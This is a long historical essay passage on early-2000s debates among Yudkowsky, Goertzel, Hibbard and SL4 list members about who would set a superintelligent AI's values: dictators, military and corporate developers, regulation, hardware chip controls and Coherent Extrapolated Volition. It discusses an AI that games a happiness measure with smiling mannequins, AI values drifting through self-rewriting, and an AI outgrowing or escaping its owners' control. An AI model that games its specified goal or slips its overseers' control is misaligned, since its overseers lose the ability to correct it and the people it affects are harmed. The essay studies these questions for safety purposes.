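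A developer could also keep some parts of the design and drop others. Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics was simple enough to build into any existing AI with explicitly stated goals. On its own, it makes an AI defer to whoever it believes knows what its goals ought to be. In his design, the AI defers to its programmers, and only while it is young. Someone else could make it defer permanently to a dictator. External reference semantics is the easiest of the three mechanisms to build, and also the most useful to a dictator if he leaves out the other two, which would let the AI outgrow him.

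A dictator's AI would not necessarily rebel against him. When people asked Yudkowsky whether an AI would decide to serve its own goals instead of humanity's, he replied: "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" He argued that complicated motives do not appear in source code by themselves, any more than pizzas grow on palm trees. He meant this to be reassuring, but it also implies that a dictator's AI would have no sympathy for the dictator's victims unless somebody had put it there.

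Yudkowsky's best reply would have been much like Leitl's in 2000, that the dictator could not control what he had built. Yudkowsky believed that any scheme that relied on keeping an AI ignorant or restrained would fail once the AI became intelligent enough. But he was also publishing a design, hoping others would improve on it, and the dictator's engineers could read it too.

### Skill as a safeguard

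Yudkowsky had an answer to bad developers who came after the first Friendly AI. He imagined a future in which every new superintelligence ran its own territory by its own definition of Friendliness. Most would be good, but sooner or later one would be an "evil aggressor AI". Alternatively, defences might become impregnable, and some ruling class would torture trillions of captives without anyone being able to intervene. He therefore expected the first Friendly AI to become what he called a Sysop, an operating system for the Solar System that would leave people alone unless they tried to harm somebody.

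A Sysop would deal with every later rogue developer, but only if the right people built the first AI. In 2000 Samantha Atkins had asked why a team with white hats should build it before one with black hats, and Yudkowsky did not answer her. He came closer to an answer in his policy chapter, where he argued that the main force already favouring Friendliness was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to understand the problem.

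He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line high above human ability that sinks as computers get faster. Below it is a row of peaks, one for each research project. When the line touches the highest peak, that project succeeds. He wrote that anyone able to build an AI on an ordinary desktop computer in 2001 would be vastly smarter than he was, and he hoped they would also know far more about Friendly AI.

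Cheap computing power weakens this safeguard. He listed five things that matter:

1. The intelligence needed to create an AI, which falls as computing power grows.
2. The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which stays the same.
3. The intelligence needed to apply such a theory.
4. The intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary.
5. How far differences in intelligence affect a project's progress, compared with differences in funding and luck.

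As building an AI takes less skill, people who could never have worked out a theory of Friendliness become able to build one. With enough computing power any good hacker could do it, and with still more it could happen by accident. If funding comes to matter more than talent, safety depends on how widely researchers already know and accept a theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky complained of a similar situation in 2023, when companies with enough chips could build systems they did not understand.

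He also expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a rival who skipped it would gain little. But if computers became so powerful that developers could evolve an AI by trial and error, Friendliness would be most of the work and a project that skipped it would win. In that case, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

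All five items on the list concern intelligence, and even willingness to accept Friendliness is presented as increasing with it. That is reasonable for careless developers, since a more intelligent researcher is more likely to see that a vague instruction could kill everyone. But a brilliant researcher can understand Friendliness and still prefer an AI that serves his government. The argument gives no reason to expect the most capable team to be the kindest, and greater skill makes a self-interested developer more dangerous.

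### Regulation, bans and the "rogue state"

Yudkowsky rejected regulation largely because nobody could check whether it had worked. The Foresight Institute's guidelines asked nanotechnologists to encrypt a replicator's blueprint, and an inspector can see whether they have done so. An inspector might also be able to confirm that an AI project uses external reference semantics, but could not tell whether the programmers had been honest with themselves about the moral statements they typed in. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code. Programmers who understood modularity would write that way anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular.

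Yudkowsky also expected legislators to choose bad rules. Nearly every proposal he had heard was for an unbreakable command, which he thought would fail against an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would meanwhile force its ideas on all the others. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing. Bill Hibbard attacked this dismissal of politics in a 2003 critique, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply.

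The argument about verification is strong against a law that tries to certify an AI as Friendly, but weaker against a more modest law, such as one that forbids secret projects or requires developers to disclose who gives the AI its goals. It also counts against Yudkowsky's own alternative, which was informal pressure. If a court with powers of investigation cannot find out whether programmers are being honest with their AI, neither can the people he wanted to exert that pressure.

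Yudkowsky was even harsher about relinquishment, Joy's proposal to halt dangerous research. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that if humanity could agree to abandon AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. As a test case, he wanted to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Meanwhile, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement".

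He thought people supported bans because they could not bear to accept any risk. They might reject a 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of a 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, even though the total risk of the second option is 85.5 per cent.

In its policy chapter, *Creating Friendly AI* discusses builders who care less about safety mainly when it considers restrictions on AI research. Yudkowsky wrote that if society outlawed such research or treated it as irresponsible, the leading project would more probably belong to "a fringe group, rogue state, or some other social faction" less concerned with Friendliness. In an Extropians thread in June 2002, a poster who was almost certainly Yudkowsky argued that attempts to slow AI would slow universities and non-profits before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before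 rogue states.

A ban restrains only the people who obey it, but how much this matters depends on whether the others can carry on alone. A rogue state that relies on foreign chips and published research would also slow down once it lost access to them. Yudkowsky assumed that computing power would keep growing regardless of what happened to AI research, so any delay would only put the technology in worse hands. He used the rogue developer as a reason for well-meaning developers to hurry, and said little about what to do if the rogue was ahead even without a ban.

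Another member of the Extropians list, who signed himself Rafal, thought this outcome was likely. He argued that month that unless the great powers united politically, competition between them would ensure that well-funded military laboratories built "their superhuman warriors" long before terrorists managed anything. On that view, the dangerous developers would also have a legal mandate and be able to hire excellent researchers.

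Yudkowsky's own policy was selective support, which meant speeding up the projects he favoured. He also hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" who would sign other companies' confidentiality agreements and help them make their AIs Friendly. Such a person could do a great deal for a careless company, but could help a self-interested one only if it wanted the help.

### The SL4 message on military AI

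Members of SL4 had discussed AI weapons before. In March 2001, in a thread called *Military applications of SI*, James Rogers predicted that machines would go on evaluating sensor data, controlling fire and advising commanders, but that humans would "still pull the trigger."

The subject became more concrete in May, when Stephen Reed (2002) introduced himself to the list. Reed worked for Cycorp, which was trying to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand and had entered over a million so far. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding several of Cycorp's projects, including one to extract counter-terrorism information from text. Cycorp's first product, which looked for ways an enemy could break into a computer network, was already in use at "a strategic military facility". Reed wanted to build a seed AI, and he told the list how Cycorp hoped to do it. The system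 would first represent its own behaviour, and its stored knowledge would then govern that behaviour. A seed AI was still a long way off, because the system did not yet have goals of its own and could not modify its code.

On 27 June, Yudkowsky (2002) conceded a point to Reed in *Military Friendly AI*. He would have liked to say that military development was too dangerous to consider, but he could not derive that conclusion from his theory. He argued that a researcher who could work on a military project in good conscience could build a Friendly AI that advised commanders or even controlled a weapon. He saw no reason why killing people for seemingly good reasons should corrupt an AI, though it might corrupt a human. If the war turned out to be unjust, the AI should "say 'Oops' and get over it" once it grew up.

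Yudkowsky took the argument further than Reed needed, imagining a researcher who tells the AI that the war is unjust, but that it must fight anyway to keep the funding coming, so that it can grow up and save more lives than it took. Only a mind very alien to humans could obey without moral after-effects, and he thought an AI would have such a mind. The most important thing was that the researcher had told the AI the truth. He conceded that a critic might refuse to trust anyone who tried this, but said this was an objection to the researcher, not to combat AI.

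He was assessing the danger to the AI's moral development. He did not discuss what the war might do to the people on the losing side, or to anyone who had to live under the winners. An AI that matures morally and regrets an unjust conquest may be able to undo it, but only if the conquerors allow it to mature.

Yudkowsky did take seriously the risk of permanently damaging a Friendly AI. He named two ways to do it: telling the AI something you do not believe yourself, and giving bad content or feedback to the parts of it that correct mistakes and allow moral growth. He thought a military project might well do both. If the Singularity Institute sold an AI for targeting advertisements and it refused to promote cigarettes, he wrote, the institute would refund the customer and hold an enormous celebration, because the AI had begun to see through its programmers' moral arguments. If a military AI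 refused to fight a particular war, its commanders would treat the refusal as a malfunction and overrule it. They would invent justifications and perhaps alter the AI directly "to bring it back into line", which he said would definitely break the development of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky used two copies of one AI to illustrate the difference between a mind and a weapon. Opposing armies can use the same model of rifle, but if each had a copy of the same Friendly AI, and the copies could talk to each other, he strongly suspected that at least one would stop fighting. He cited Hanson's argument that fully rational agents cannot agree to disagree. Friendly AI could produce a soldier of conscience who would die before fighting for the wrong side, but not a weapon. Yudkowsky wondered whether anyone could explain that to a general or write it into a DARPA grant. If someone who knew the military said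 no, he would take that as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with weapons money.

This concession is larger than it looks, because in 2000 he had defended trust in "the engineer who makes it", as though the engineer's intentions settled the matter. In the 2002 message, the engineer may be honest, skilled and committed to Friendliness, and the project can still go wrong because his superiors want something else. That could happen even if the estimate that 80 per cent of AI scientists mean well is correct.

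Yudkowsky wrote that the danger could arise beyond the armed forces, wherever the developers answer to a higher authority "that cares about X more than the Singularity", and he mentioned commercial projects specifically. Almost every well-funded project has an authority of that kind. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had already accepted that a company would not want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. He thought this harmless in a simple tool. By his own account, though, somebody has to let a more capable version grow up, and an executive who likes having a docile tool this year will probably want next year's more capable version to be docile too.

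Yudkowsky described the commander's interference only as a way of breaking Friendliness, so the problem remained one of failed engineering. He did not discuss what would happen if the commander succeeded and got an AI that was both very capable and reliably docile, presumably because he did not expect an AI far beyond human ability to stay docile. But an AI would not need to be anywhere near that level to help a commander win a war or put down a revolt.

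### Goertzel's Novamente draft

Three months before the military message, Goertzel had posted a different plan for keeping an AI friendly. Yudkowsky had asked about the goal system of Novamente, the AI Goertzel was designing, and Goertzel (2002) sent the list a rough draft from a book in progress, under the title *Novamente goal system*. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals with Friendliness at the top, but Goertzel thought he could get much the same effect by constantly feeding activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as special cases of it.

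Goertzel doubted that the result would last. If the AI made a small error while rewriting itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use that worse judgement to guide the next rewrite, and so on. If each rewrite preserved 99 per cent of the previous version's meaning (an invented figure), about 37 per cent of the original would remain after a hundred rewrites. Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to notice and correct such errors, since it would regard its idea of Friendliness as only an approximation. Goertzel argued that the AI would be checking for errors with the same faculty that had deteriorated. Ordering it never to change the concept would not help either, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its connections to the others, and those would be changing too.

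He thought regular contact with friendly people might be the only way to keep the AI's idea of Friendliness close to a human one, much as people in the same culture keep one another's concepts in line. He did not claim this was certain to work. According to *I've just read Ben's article*, a list member's summary of an essay Goertzel wrote that May, he wanted to give an AI its ethics through both hard-wiring and teaching.

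In 2000 Goertzel had been the only person to put "evil humans using AI in evil ways" first, but the Novamente draft does not address who would choose the AI's friends. An AI that takes its values from the people around it will learn different ones in a barracks than in a university, and its owners decide where to put it. Yudkowsky's approach needed good people at the start, but the AI was supposed to manage without them afterwards. Goertzel's needed them for as long as the AI kept changing, so anyone who gained control of it later could still corrupt it. But if the wrong people had built it, better people might still be able to improve its values.

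## Bill Hibbard's 2003 challenge: who will set the AI's values?

Bill Hibbard came to AI from weather visualization, where he was the main author of Vis5D, a program that lets scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions. In 2002 he published *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He told Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that the book's main point was the public's need to understand and control AI above the human level. On 9 May 2003 he criticized the Singularity Institute's plans on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists, starting an argument that lasted three weeks.

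Yudkowsky had dismissed regulation in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* and put his hopes in the brightest researchers. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that researchers would not choose the values of the most powerful AIs. He expected individuals to have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them to mean well. But they would publish the ideas, sell them or produce them for hire, or a government would seize them and forbid publication, as he said had happened to encryption research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. He thought the most dangerous AIs would be those that formed close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

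Hibbard thought the only remedy was a broad public movement that would push elected governments to regulate AI, as they already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution, and to set up an agency to monitor its development.

Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and left programmers to choose the values that would guide a young AI's learning. Yudkowsky regarded these as gaps in an unfinished theory. Hibbard regarded them as loopholes, because the owner of an AI could define the words to suit himself. (He also attacked the institute's theory of how intelligence works, which has little to do with who controls it.)

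### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky replied just after midnight. His argument ran roughly like this:

1. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose. The problem is people who do it by accident.
2. Anyone who knows how to give an AI any set of values also knows how to give it a set that represents humanity fairly. Fair schemes are easy to think of, and making an AI follow one is very hard.
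3. Anyone who lacks this knowledge will get an AI that does something other than what he meant. People who quarrel over its values are "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".
4. Anyone who did master the art would not use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power.
5. So "there is nothing to fight over". What matters is whether the builders are competent.

He also had a moral reason. At the start of the twentieth century, American women and black Americans could not vote, and he thought future people would almost certainly find his own generation just as barbaric. He therefore thought it would be unfair for any civilisation to impose its present values on the next billion years, and he still wanted an AI that could outgrow its builders' morality and represent the whole species. He wrote that builders who committed to that standard would have no conflicts of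 interest left, but Hibbard was asking about organisations that would not commit to it.

Hibbard's critique was about self-interested developers and did not mention anyone who wanted to destroy the world. Yudkowsky's opening claim is probably true, but it is about malicious developers.

### Being able to be fair

The claim that a builder who can specify any values can specify fair ones is also true, but it doesn't give him a reason to do so. Hibbard later put the point into mathematics. In the design that Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed, an AI learns how much each person would value a possible future and adds up the results:

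U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the value the first person puts on that future, c₁ is the weight the AI gives to that person, and the weights add up to 1. In the fair version everybody has the same weight, and Hibbard adds an adjustment that favours the least satisfied. A private owner could instead set the weights in proportion to each person's shareholding, or give one person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

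Suppose there are ten people and two plans. The first plan gives everybody a value of 0.6. The second gives the AI's owner 1 and the other nine 0.1 each. With equal weights, and leaving out Hibbard's adjustment, the first plan scores 0.6 and the second 0.19, so the AI picks the first. If all the weight is on the owner, the first plan still scores 0.6 but the second scores 1, so the AI picks the second. The owner only has to change the weights to get this result, because the hard part, learning what people value and getting the AI to act on it, is much the same in both cases.

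Yudkowsky would have objected that no such AI would stay under its owner's control, and Goertzel, who disagreed with him about much else, partly agreed. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) thought that a rule like "Obey your human masters" was too specific to survive while an AI repeatedly rewrote itself. He thought a lust for power might well survive, because it is simple and abstract, but the AI would then want power for itself, which would not help its owner. Goertzel called these ideas intuitions and wanted to test them on primitive self-modifying systems. He also doubted that Yudkowsky's "humaneness" would survive, so on his view a benevolent developer would have nearly as much trouble as a tyrant in getting an AI to keep its original values.

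Even if the tyrant really would be committing suicide, that deters him only if he believes it. Yudkowsky expected some people to believe that "AIs just do what they're told", and he feared that with enough computing power they could build an AI by brute force and destroy the world. He told Hibbard that anyone who gave an AI the goal of profit or military power was a threat for this reason. Hibbard and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that a profit-seeking company with a giant computer could be deadly, though Hibbard thought the company would get what it wanted and Yudkowsky thought it would kill everyone by mistake. An agency that could keep the company away from the computer would help in either case.

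Yudkowsky replied that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them themselves. Like his 2001 objection to regulation, this is an argument against certifying projects as safe but not against stopping them, and by 2023 he was asking governments to stop them.

### Whether skill brings good character

Yudkowsky asserted that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would be above using it for selfish ends. He wrote that he found the alternative "hard to believe", and only hinted at why. One hint was that the work requires a deep understanding of morality, which he called "a high and beautiful sorcery". Con men also understand what other people value and use that understanding to rob them, though perhaps people who study morality as closely as this work requires do become better.

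His other hint was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Yudkowsky thought anyone capable of creating a Friendly AI would understand the puzzle deeply and could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. But players have a reason to cooperate when the other side can retaliate, and the owner of the first superintelligence would have nobody to fear. Two governments could also cooperate in ways that harm everyone else.

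The person with the skill to build an AI is also not always the one who gives the orders. Hibbard predicted that wealthy organisations would buy or seize the key research. Yudkowsky replied that the institute was a non-profit, said "I am not for sale at any price", and added that he controlled only his own choices. That was a fair answer for himself, but Hibbard was worried about researchers who were for sale and governments that would take the work without paying.

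Nine years later, Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated Hibbard in public. In their *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser warned that a superintelligent machine might be able to learn human values and still not care about them, because "capability does not imply motivation". His point about machines also applies to the people who build them.

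A reader who commented on the dialogue gave better arguments for Yudkowsky's conclusion than Yudkowsky had. The commenter argued that a project intended to benefit everyone will find money and support more easily than one that serves an exclusive club, and that people who notice unfair treatment will protest. These pressures should help with projects that recruit openly, but a military laboratory need not tell its staff whom the AI will serve. The commenter also argued that a club's AI would not be so terrible. If its members cared enough about other people to leave them 0.001 per cent of its resources, the result would be worse than a fair one by a factor of 100,000, which the commenter considered negligible next to the difference between a Friendly AI and an unFriendly one. Someone who accepts this calculation has a reason to put preventing accidents first even if selfish builders are common.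 But the argument requires the club to care a little about outsiders, and many rulers have wanted to hurt the people they ruled.

### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought he and Hibbard were talking about different kinds of AI. He listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics and rejected all of them. On 11 May Hibbard went through the list.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
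|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence includes foreseeing long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on both computers and algorithms, and powerful organisations will get hold of the essential algorithms. |
| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI. Everyone's AI improves at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed how to train young AIs and how AIs would evolve. |
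| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | Government workers already regulate nuclear power. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
| Officials can understand some of the choices in a design, and society's conflict with the builders over those choices matters more than differences in the builders' competence. | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for victory may kill many people. |

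Hibbard had not made most of these assumptions, but he did need a version of the last one, and this was where he and Yudkowsky differed. Hibbard took for granted that several organisations could build AIs that work, in which case society has a great deal to lose from the wrong choice of values. Yudkowsky thought this situation would hardly ever arise. If almost any badly built AI kills everyone, the builders' competence matters far more than whose side they are on.

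Hibbard also addressed who would bring up a young AI, a question Goertzel's Novamente draft had left open. He wanted its teachers to be well-adjusted people whom the public could monitor and officials would screen as they screen people who control major weapons.

Another list member, Durant Schoon, defended the institute on 14 May. He argued that an AI that understood where its values came from would be harder to corrupt, since it could work them out again if someone changed them. Hibbard answered that a mind can judge values only by other values, so somebody has to choose the ones it starts with. He warned that if the institute left those vague for fear of making an error, powerful people would fill them in, and wrote, "I think we disagree on the greatest source of that danger".

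### Fast and slow takeoff

On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the key disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. Some people on the list expected a hard takeoff, while others expected a soft one, in which researchers would approach true AI gradually and governments and outside reviewers would have time to act. He thought Hibbard's safeguards suited a soft takeoff, and that much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard one. He himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

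Hibbard took up the suggestion three days later. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because no current research was making progress on connecting words to experience. A machine cannot reason well about horses, he argued, unless it links the word to the sight, sound and smell of them. After that he expected years or decades more before the Singularity, since even a superintelligence would need long experience to become wise. He also doubted that anyone could hide such a machine for long in an open society full of whistle-blowers. That left three policies to choose from:

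- Prohibit AI, as Joy had proposed. Hibbard thought that people would want the benefits too much, and that nobody could stop outlaws from building it.
- Allow AI without regulation, which he said was the view of the institute and most of SL4. He thought wealthy institutions would then almost certainly build something unsafe. He also thought that voters would demand action as soon as machines began to surprise them.
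- Allow AI and regulate it. He called this the best of a set of bad alternatives, and said it need not interfere with research until some project made a breakthrough.

Hibbard conceded that regulation would be too late if the Singularity came too fast for governments to react. Schoon had already written that in a rapid ascent "no regulatory guidelines will be able to help us".

Goertzel's explanation works better for the argument about regulation than for the one about motives. A faster takeoff gives other people less time to correct the builders, but it doesn't change what the builders want. A hard takeoff therefore makes Hibbard's question about who will set the AI's values more urgent, while making regulation, his remedy, less effective.

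Yudkowsky had written in the message of 10 May that he was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. Powerful organisations might own programs with major social effects, but if those programs could not rapidly improve themselves, they were "not the kind of AI I worry about". He might even dismiss disputes over them as "ordinary politics".

The subject was important, and a researcher is free to choose his own, but if progress is gradual, this choice leaves out most of what Hibbard feared. Hibbard described dangers from AI that does not have to redesign itself. In his 2014 book he imagined a corporation called Omniscience that supplies everyone with a talking electronic companion. Its central AI learns who influences whom, predicts which ideas will spread, and works out how to promote public policies that favour the company. The chief executive cannot follow its reasoning,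 so he gives up and tells it to maximise profits. Hibbard also wrote that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

"Ordinary politics" is a poor name for this, because in ordinary politics rulers need other people to fight and work for them, and those people can refuse. Gradual progress also matters to anyone who expects it to end in a hard takeoff, because an organisation that had grown rich and powerful from earlier AIs would be well placed to build the first self-improving AI and choose its goals.

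### A draft law

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met. He asked for one rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. Three days later Hibbard sent him one, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

The rule covers any machine that learns, meaning its responses change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, high enough to exempt most ordinary computing. Such a machine must start with a single value, human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language.

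Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce this. Under the strict version, only the government could build such machines, in something like the Manhattan Project, possibly with several competing designs. Officials could exempt learning programs that had no chance of becoming intelligent. Under the looser version, private projects could also get licences, but inspectors would work within their design teams. Either way, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews.

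To catch illegal projects, Hibbard proposed controls on hardware. Chips are everywhere, but few companies have the factories to make them, so the government could require a built-in check in every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. The chips would stop working if someone joined enough of them together to work on one problem without an inspection certificate. The police could also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many experts, and experts take bribes and fall out with one another. Treaties would forbid military use of the largest learning machines, with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

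Hibbard listed "wild cards" that could defeat the plan. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence on 10¹¹ operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the limit. Or Saddam Hussein might use four lorry-loads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2s, hire brilliant designers and create an unsafe Singularity in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The second scenario was one of the few descriptions in the exchange of a rogue developer in the usual sense.

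Yudkowsky objected to the prescribed value. Hibbard quoted him the next day as saying that an AI could satisfy it with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" whose faces looked happy. The AI would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would understand the difference between short-term pleasure and a happy life. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. They argued about this again in 2006.

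Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Hibbard assumed the AI would care about what he meant by happiness, but his law only required it to value what a program could recognise. His enforcement plan, however, does not depend on that value. A government could license large computers, put checks in chips and send in inspectors without requiring anyone to build an AI that maximises smiles. Yudkowsky had asked for a rule that would improve the odds, and limiting who could run the biggest machines was more promising than the rule Hibbard wrote.

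### Voters and engineers

The draft confirmed Yudkowsky's fears about politicians. "There is no divine right of democracy", he wrote on 29 May. He argued that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that Hibbard had just shown how well-meaning legislators might pass a law that killed everyone. Samantha Atkins, who in 2000 had asked by what right Yudkowsky and his "nerds" would keep the technology to themselves, now distrusted the public too. She wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map.

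Hibbard said this contempt reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always lead to misery when they get power. His comparison was harsh, but Atkins and Yudkowsky had missed part of his case. They were explaining why voters would be bad at designing an AI, while Hibbard wanted voters involved mainly to stop a few people from designing one for their own benefit. Someone who cannot find Iraq on a map may still notice when others are taking away his job or his rights.

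Yudkowsky had also admitted that nobody could enforce Friendly AI on a person who actually opposed it: "No way. Not a chance." Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked, how would it enforce its design except through government? Only building AI first fits what Yudkowsky had written in 2001 and 2003. If one group is going to do that and settle the matter, everyone else has good reason to ask about its motives.

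### How an official would recognise a safe design

Hibbard never explained how his inspectors would recognise a safe AI. He pointed out that governments employ very clever people, as they did in the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove to the regulators that their designs were safe. But that requirement is useful only if the regulators know what counts as proof. Nuclear inspectors know what a meltdown is and roughly what causes it, but in 2003 nobody had a comparable account of how a superintelligent AI would go wrong. Under Hibbard's draft, inspectors could have approved the machine with the mannequins after confirming that its only starting value was human happiness.

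Hibbard continued to work on the problem. In *Open Source AI*, he proposed publishing designs so that many people could look for errors and owners would find corruption harder. His 2014 book, whose title page lists MIRI alongside his university, describes a way of testing an AI in a simulated world. One program learns a model of the real world, and the AI under test acts inside that model. People wait until the simulation has finished to study the futures the AI tried to bring about, so it cannot gain anything by offering them a bribe. Hibbard noticed that the testers might be tempted even without an offer, since they would know what such an AI could do for them in the real world, so he proposed publishing the test results.

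By 2015 Hibbard was less hopeful about legislation. He told Muehlhauser that some regulation was inevitable but that an effective law would be hard to write. America's main banking law of 1933 was 37 pages long and its 2010 successor was 848, largely, he thought, because the banks' lawyers had helped to write it. He expected AI companies to have many lawyers too, with AIs to help them. He still believed, as he had since 2001, that the largest risks were political.

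By 2012, the institute had moved some way towards Hibbard's position. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser that year, Hibbard said he worried more about an AI that knew exactly what its wealthy masters wanted and dominated everyone else for their benefit than about one that failed to learn human values. Muehlhauser called the political problem very hard and said he was unsure whether the technical one was harder. He was "very worried" about AIs designed to serve a narrow group, and "just as worried" about altruistic builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously enough.

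## Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004) and the question of terrorist programmers

In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that fair goals for an AI were easy to think of but that making an AI follow them was very hard. A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he described one such goal in detail. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the answer. SL4's members first called the idea collective volition, but most people now call it CEV.

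Yudkowsky did not consider this the urgent part of Friendly AI. He wrote that the hard part was finding any way to state a goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species. Without a technical solution, a designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". CEV was his plan for what to do with an AI once somebody could control its goals, and he warned that people would enjoy arguing about it far too much.

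### How the extrapolation works

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called the request Fred's decision and used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, so giving him box A would obey his request but not help him.

The AI would model every living person and predict how each one's choices would change under four conditions:

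- They knew more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the AI leaves the killing out.
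- They had grown up farther together. The AI also predicts how people would influence one another, since nobody forms opinions alone in a padded cell.

These predictions can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky named three quantities for the AI to track. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

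The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, which is what "coherent" means. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than making it happen. Yudkowsky imagined that our distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

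The AI mostly leaves things alone where wishes conflict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example that nearly everybody would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own pizza. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut itself down, and never to guess.

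Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic" because humanity's extrapolated volition could replace it with something else, such as a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. That June, he told SL4 that the AI would treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than try to satisfy humanity as an outside party.

### What the procedure was for

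Yudkowsky listed seven aims. Most of them concern mistakes that well-meaning programmers could make:

- Defend humans, their future and their better nature. He feared an AI that kept everyone safe from pain and took away their liberty.
- Allow for moral growth, so that the AI would not be stuck with the values of 2004.
- Spare humankind an eternity of wishing that the programmers had done something differently. He complained that everybody else wanted to give AIs a few great moral principles, with no way out if the principles were wrong.
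- Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind.
- Avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic.
- Keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. As people grew wiser, their direct votes would gradually take over from the extrapolation.
- Help people.

Yudkowsky's aim of not hijacking humanity's destiny was a rule for the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He admitted that they would influence the future, because somebody has to write the starting procedure, but they could refuse to favour themselves. They could turn the AI off before its final launch but not adjust the result to suit their tastes: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first version failed, he would allow them perhaps three tries. Choosing among three results would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.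 He thought anyone who needed many more tries was incompetent.

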